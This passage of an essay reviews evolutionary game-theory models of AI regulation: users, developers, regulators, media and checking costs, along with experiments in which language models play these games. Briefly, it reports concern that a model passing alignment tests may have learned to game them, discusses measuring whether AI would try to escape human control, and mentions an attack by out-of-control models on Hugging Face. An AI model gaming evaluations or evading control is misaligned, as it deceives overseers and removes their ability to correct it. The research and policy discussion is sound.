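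METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public can learn METR's verdict, see that it differs from the company's, and know that evidence is missing. This is some evidence that METR is independent, but much weaker evidence that its verdict is accurate, because outsiders cannot check the reasoning against the material that persuaded the evaluators.

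Full publication would not solve this problem either. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have yet to agree on how to measure whether advanced AI would try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests has just learned to game them. Two careful evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions, and users would not know which one deserved the better reputation.

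METR's funding also differs from that of the model's regulators. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not pay METR for the work and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff. Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies. This avoids an obvious conflict of interest, but it also means that users cannot cut METR's income by refusing to adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model. METR does rely on developers in another way. It says that AI companies have provided access to their models and tokens, the units in which developers measure AI use.

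METR cannot impose fines either. In the model, a regulator that only published its findings would leave u at zero, and developers would gain by cutting corners even if every user were discerning. Publication could still influence developers if users, investors or governments reacted to what METR found about a particular company, but the model's users react only to the regulator.

### Harm to others and competition between developers

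In the model, only the person who adopts an unsafe system suffers from it. Real AI can harm people whether or not they adopt it. IT之家, for example, mentions an attack that METR helped investigate, in which out-of-control OpenAI models targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Harm that affects all users equally doesn't change which of them earns more, so it doesn't affect whom they copy. If an unsafe system gives its user a benefit of 2 but does harm of 3 to other people, users would still copy those who adopt it. This copying makes discerning users less likely to survive alongside users who always trust, but the harm makes their caution more valuable. When enforcement is too expensive, their refusal to use mildly beneficial AI could be good for society.

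Developers in the model do not compete directly, so cutting corners saves them 0.5 but gives them no lead over rivals. If cutting corners also won them extra business worth w, they would comply only if u > c_P + w. The fine of 1.5 would then be too small whenever w was above 1.

A government could respond with a larger fine. When regulators depend on rewards for catching unsafe developers, a larger fine makes them enforce less. A larger fine doesn't have this effect in TCC with discerning users, because regulators enforce to keep their funding. Discerning users would therefore be especially useful in a competitive industry, as long as developers cannot escape the fine.

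Alalawi and colleagues note that companies could move to places with lighter rules, and that real users choose between AI systems. They suggest modelling regulatory blocs as loosely connected islands, where developers move to the bloc whose rules suit them and regulators copy more successful blocs. They add that in the real AI race, staying at the frontier seems to take priority over safety research.

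### The paper's policy advice

Most of the policy advice aims to make enforcement cheaper or regulators' reputations more reliable. Evaluating advanced AI requires expensive hardware and scarce experts, and public bodies compete with developers for both. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build their own capacity to assess large AI systems, citing Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) as an example. They also recommend subsidies for organisations that show promise in making regulation more effective.

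When enforcement costs 5 and funding is 4, the stability conditions imply that a subsidy of more than 1 makes TCC stable, but only if regulators lose it when they stop enforcing. If lax regulators receive it too, it gives them no added reason to enforce. The government therefore has to tell strict regulators from lax ones, just as users do.

The authors want public institutions to help users do this by providing information on which regulators and methods are reliable. They call model registration an essential prerequisite because users need to know which evaluation belongs to which AI system. They also suggest that evaluators register their experiments in advance and later explain how they dealt with unexpected findings. This would make it harder to run a few easy tests and present them as a thorough evaluation. Academics and commentators could help by telling users how well regulation works.

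Some of the advice goes beyond what the model can support. The paper says regulators need a high capacity to identify unsafe developers. This is plausible, but detection never fails in the model, so the simulations do not show how much detection is enough. The suggestions to monitor large training runs and coordinate internationally rest on other research, because the model does not include computing power or countries.

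## Later models: news media, the cost of checking and language-model agents

In the 2024 model, users learn each regulator's record for free, and every encounter is a one-off. Four later papers change these assumptions or replace the simulated players with language models. Overlapping teams around Han wrote all four, without Alalawi.

### Commentators who advise users

In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) add commentators, meaning journalists and other opinion leaders, as a fourth population. A commentator who pays to investigate gives correct advice. One who does not investigate guesses, and is wrong half the time in the paper's runs. Correct advice improves a commentator's reputation and wrong advice damages it. Users either follow the advice or never use AI.

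The paper first assumes that all commentators investigate. If they investigate developers, the system settles in TCD, where developers comply even though regulators do not enforce. Fines are unnecessary because an unsafe developer gets no users and earns nothing, while a safe one earns 3.5. If commentators investigate regulators instead, the payoffs and results are the same as with discerning users in the 2024 model, so enforcement is still needed.

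Safety can be profitable for developers even if only some commentators are diligent. Suppose that all users follow advice and a share x of commentators investigate developers. A safe developer's probability of being recommended is then higher than an unsafe developer's by x. Since a sale is worth 4 and safety costs 0.5, safety is more profitable even without fines once x is above one eighth.

Balabanova and colleagues then let commentators copy whichever of them earn more. Investigating pays if

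y·p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I

where y is the share of users who follow advice, p_w the chance that a guess is wrong, b_I the reputation gained from correct advice, c_w the reputation lost from wrong advice and c_I the cost of investigating. If everybody follows advice and half of all guesses are wrong, b_I and c_w together must be more than twice the cost. In the simulations, factual reporting collapsed when these reputational stakes were low, and unsafe development increased. (The paper's list of stable outcomes contains a slip here. It describes the good outcome with reporting on developers as one with unsafe developers and strict regulators, but the eigenvalues in its own table show safe developers and lax regulators.)

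The condition does not depend on how many developers are safe, so commentators keep investigating after all developers comply, unlike regulators who depend on rewards for catching violations. But this result holds only because commentators in the model who don't investigate guess at random. Once every developer is safe, a commentator who recommended every product would always be right without investigating. If the model allowed that strategy, commentators would probably stop investigating and unsafe development would return, much as in the cycle with rewards for regulators.

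The runs with self-interested commentators also set the risk factor at 0.2, so users gain a little even from unsafe AI and have no reason to ignore bad advice. When unsafe AI does net harm, there is a stable state in which nobody investigates, adopts, complies or enforces.

### News media without a regulator

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, remove the regulator. Users in their model can adopt everything, adopt nothing, pay for good media, or follow bad media that are free and right half the time. Good media identify a developer correctly with probability q, usually 90%. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and a developer gains 0.4 from a sale.

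When good media were 90% accurate, safe AI survived as long as those media cost users less than about 0.35 and safety cost developers less than about 0.25. The higher either cost was, the more accurate the media had to be. If all users follow good media with accuracy q, safety raises a developer's chance of a sale from 1 − q to q, so developers gain from safety only if 0.4(2q − 1) exceeds its cost. At a cost of 0.1, the media must be right more than 62.5% of the time.

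Even then, adoption and safety rose and fell. In one of the paper's examples, where good media cost 0.05 and safety costs 0.2, paying for good media is a user's best choice only when between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Above that range, users do better by adopting everything, so they stop paying for information. Unsafe developers then exploit them, and good media become valuable again. The 2024 model could not produce this cycle because discerning users never competed in it with users who always trust.

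The cycle can also fail to start. The example kept cycling when half of developers were safe at the start, but with 45% safe it collapsed until nobody adopted AI and all developers were unsafe. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried about 1.17 million starting points, with somewhat different costs, and 38.6% of them led to collapse. That figure may not be exact, because the printed equations multiply each strategy's growth by one minus its own share, which is right for comparing two strategies with each other but not for comparing each of four with the average. In simulations with 100 users and 50 developers, occasional random choices let the populations recover even from a start in complete collapse.

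The authors give examples of companies responding to media coverage. Google adjusted its AI search summaries in 2024 after one suggested putting glue on pizza, and OpenAI dropped contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising the company after Vox reported on them. These cases show that publicity can change what companies do. In the model, however, the media exert pressure by leading users to stop adopting a company's products, and the examples don't show that this happened. The model also leaves out media bias, conflicting sources and harm to people other than the user.

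### When users have to check for themselves

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier models treat trusting an AI system and adopting it as the same thing. Someone who adopts a system but verifies everything it produces hardly trusts it. They define trust as checking less often when checking has a cost, so researchers can measure it by watching what people do.

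In their model, the same user and developer meet for ten rounds. The developer is either safe or unsafe throughout, and the user follows one of five strategies:

| Strategy | When the user adopts | When the user checks |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | every round | never |
| Never adopt | never | never |
| Tit-for-tat | first round, then only if the developer was safe last time | every round |
| Learn to trust | like tit-for-tat, but always after three safe rounds in a row | every round at first, then a quarter of the time |
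| Learn to distrust | like tit-for-tat, but never after three unsafe rounds in a row | every round at first, then a quarter of the time |

Users who have learned to trust or distrust go back to tit-for-tat if a check proves them wrong. Users who learn to trust check less often, which raises their payoff when the developer is safe. If each check then lowers the payoff by 0.5, users earn 3.5 per round with tit-for-tat, about 3.76 by learning to trust, and the full 4 by never checking.

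Regulators appear only as a fixed penalty for unsafe developers. (Bashir and colleagues write the penalty as v and the cost of checking as ε, letters that have other meanings in the 2024 paper.) They find three simple long-run outcomes:

- Nobody adopts AI and developers are unsafe. This is stable if unsafe AI does net harm.
- Everybody adopts unsafe AI. This is stable if unsafe AI is still of some use and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
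- Everybody adopts safe AI. This is stable if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

In the third outcome, users never check. A large enough penalty alone can therefore keep AI safe, which seems to conflict with the paper's conclusion that regulation alone is not enough. But a penalty does not guarantee that people will start using AI, since the first outcome can be stable at the same time. The model also assumes that regulators will impose the penalty, while the 2024 paper showed how easily they can lose the incentive to do so.

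Checking matters most when the penalty is weak. In the main runs the penalty is 0.1, well below the 0.5 cost of safety. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who always adopts, but only 0.39 from one who checks, because that user leaves after the first round. A safe developer earns 3.5 from either. If all users are willing to adopt, developers therefore earn more by being safe when at least about 11% of users check.

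What happened in these runs depended on the cost of checking:

- When checking was cheap, learning to distrust became the most common strategy and developers soon became safe.
- At a cost of 0.5, the system cycled. Users who always adopt were often the most common, until unsafe developers took advantage of them and users who check made a comeback.
- At a cost of 1, users gave up checking, developers became unsafe, and users then abandoned AI.

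A low checking cost may only delay unsafe development. With a penalty this small, the paper's stability conditions rule out any lasting state in which all developers are safe, because users who never check always save a little and can slowly spread. In simulations with 100 users and 100 developers, the two learning strategies did best when the cost of a check was below about 0.2. When the penalty was raised to 1, the dominant outcome became safe AI with users who always adopt it.

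Bashir and colleagues also replaced copying with Q-learning, in which each agent tries out strategies and keeps updating its estimate of what each one earns. Developers then mostly stayed safe at a checking cost of 1, but not at 2. When agents experimented 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers were safe at a cost of 2. Experimenting keeps a few users checking, which is enough to deter unsafe development. With faster learning, fewer developers were safe because users stopped checking sooner.

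The authors conclude that governments should make checking easier, for example through standard documentation and accessible audits. Their model supports this, but it assumes that a check always reveals whether the developer is safe. A user can check a chatbot's answer, but is unlikely to notice a dangerous behaviour that appears once in a million conversations.

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026), a paper from outside Han's group, applies similar methods to users choosing between an AI agent that seeks their approval and one that audits its own actions for harm. The self-auditing agent can become dominant once enough people use it, but if its audit does not match the community's values, the community is then unable to switch away from it.

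### Language models as players

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave the 2024 payoffs to two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. In each game, three copies of the same model played the user, the developer and the regulator, without communicating. The team ran the games with FAIRGAME, open-source software that turns a payoff table into written instructions, prompts each model for a choice and records the result.

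Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, who developed the software, had already found in *FAIRGAME* (2025) that language models' choices in two classic games varied with the language of the instructions and the personality assigned to each player. The models also recognised the prisoner's dilemma when the researchers disguised it as a story about plane-crash survivors. The regulation game had the advantage of being unfamiliar, so the models were less likely to know the expected answer.

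In one-round games without conditional trust, GPT-4o agents mostly refused AI when playing users, but often enforced the rules when playing regulators, especially for higher rewards. Conditional trust made them more cooperative in all three roles. Mistral Large agents often chose trust, compliance and enforcement (TCC) without conditional trust, but when trust became conditional they switched to NDD, where nobody trusts, complies or enforces.

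When enforcement costs little, TCC and NDD are both defensible choices in the conditional-trust game because both are equilibria, meaning that no player can gain by changing its choice alone. The copying model favours TCC because populations can drift out of NDD over time, but a player who chooses only once has no history to go by. Other choices are harder to defend. In the game without conditional trust, for example, Mistral Large still favoured TCC when enforcement cost 5, although the regulator loses 1 by enforcing and could have earned 4 by not enforcing.

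Over ten rounds without conditional trust, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while its users trusted little throughout. When enforcement was expensive, GPT-4o tended towards distrust and unsafe development, which was closer to the theory than its one-round play. Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered, and TCC remained its most common outcome. The paper is inconsistent about repeated games with conditional trust. According to the results section, Mistral Large still favoured TCC, but the discussion concludes that users would not trust.

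The researchers also gave one player at a time a personality, described in a sentence or two, such as a strict or lenient regulator or a risk-taking or risk-averse user. These were one-round games with conditional trust, cheap enforcement and harmful unsafe AI, where the copying model predicts TCC. Both language models now mostly chose NDD, overturning GPT-4o's earlier result. There were a few exceptions, such as more trust from risk-taking users.

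Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models may have absorbed public distrust of institutions from their training data. The wording of the instructions could also matter. Balabanova and colleagues ran the same two models on their four-player game and published the prompt. It describes each role's two actions, then lists the payoffs for "Option A" and "Option B" without stating which action each label refers to. For the regulator, developer and user, the action described first is Option B. The prompt also tells the model to output only its choice, so the model cannot work through the sixteen possible outcomes in writing. In these runs, regulators mostly failed to enforce even when commentators investigated them, contrary to the theory.

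These experiments don't test the evolutionary models directly, because a language model that picks an option from a payoff table isn't copying other players. If it chooses to trust in 60% of runs, that measures how variable its answers are, not how far trust has spread through a population. The ten-round games let players react to each other, but the same three players meet in every round, so they can reward or punish one another directly, which the 2024 model excludes.

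### Newer language models

GPT-4o and Mistral Large are several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the regulation game on newer models. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) extended FAIRGAME to games with more than two players, and Han and others have since tested newer models on related games.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) checked whether language models understood an AI race game before having them play companies in it. Models could remember the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. Describing the same game differently could also change their choices. It is therefore risky to infer a model's view on regulation from its choices without first checking that it understands the payoffs.

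In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, on a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, they lose the units they have left with a known probability. Reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only if that probability is above one half.

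Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share of the target at every risk above zero. Four also paid at zero risk, when paying could not help anyone. Several could identify the more profitable option when asked, but this hardly changed how they played. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered stopped most payments at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then paid little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

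Huynh and colleagues also came closer to an evolutionary test. They measured what each model earned in mixed groups, then calculated which would spread if agents copied higher earners by the Fermi rule. Qwen3-235B won in a population of six, although it tended to contribute less than the others and often made its group miss the target. In a population of thirty, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always contributed exactly its share, won at moderate and high risk. The same method would work for the regulation game, with different language models competing in the roles of user, developer and regulator.
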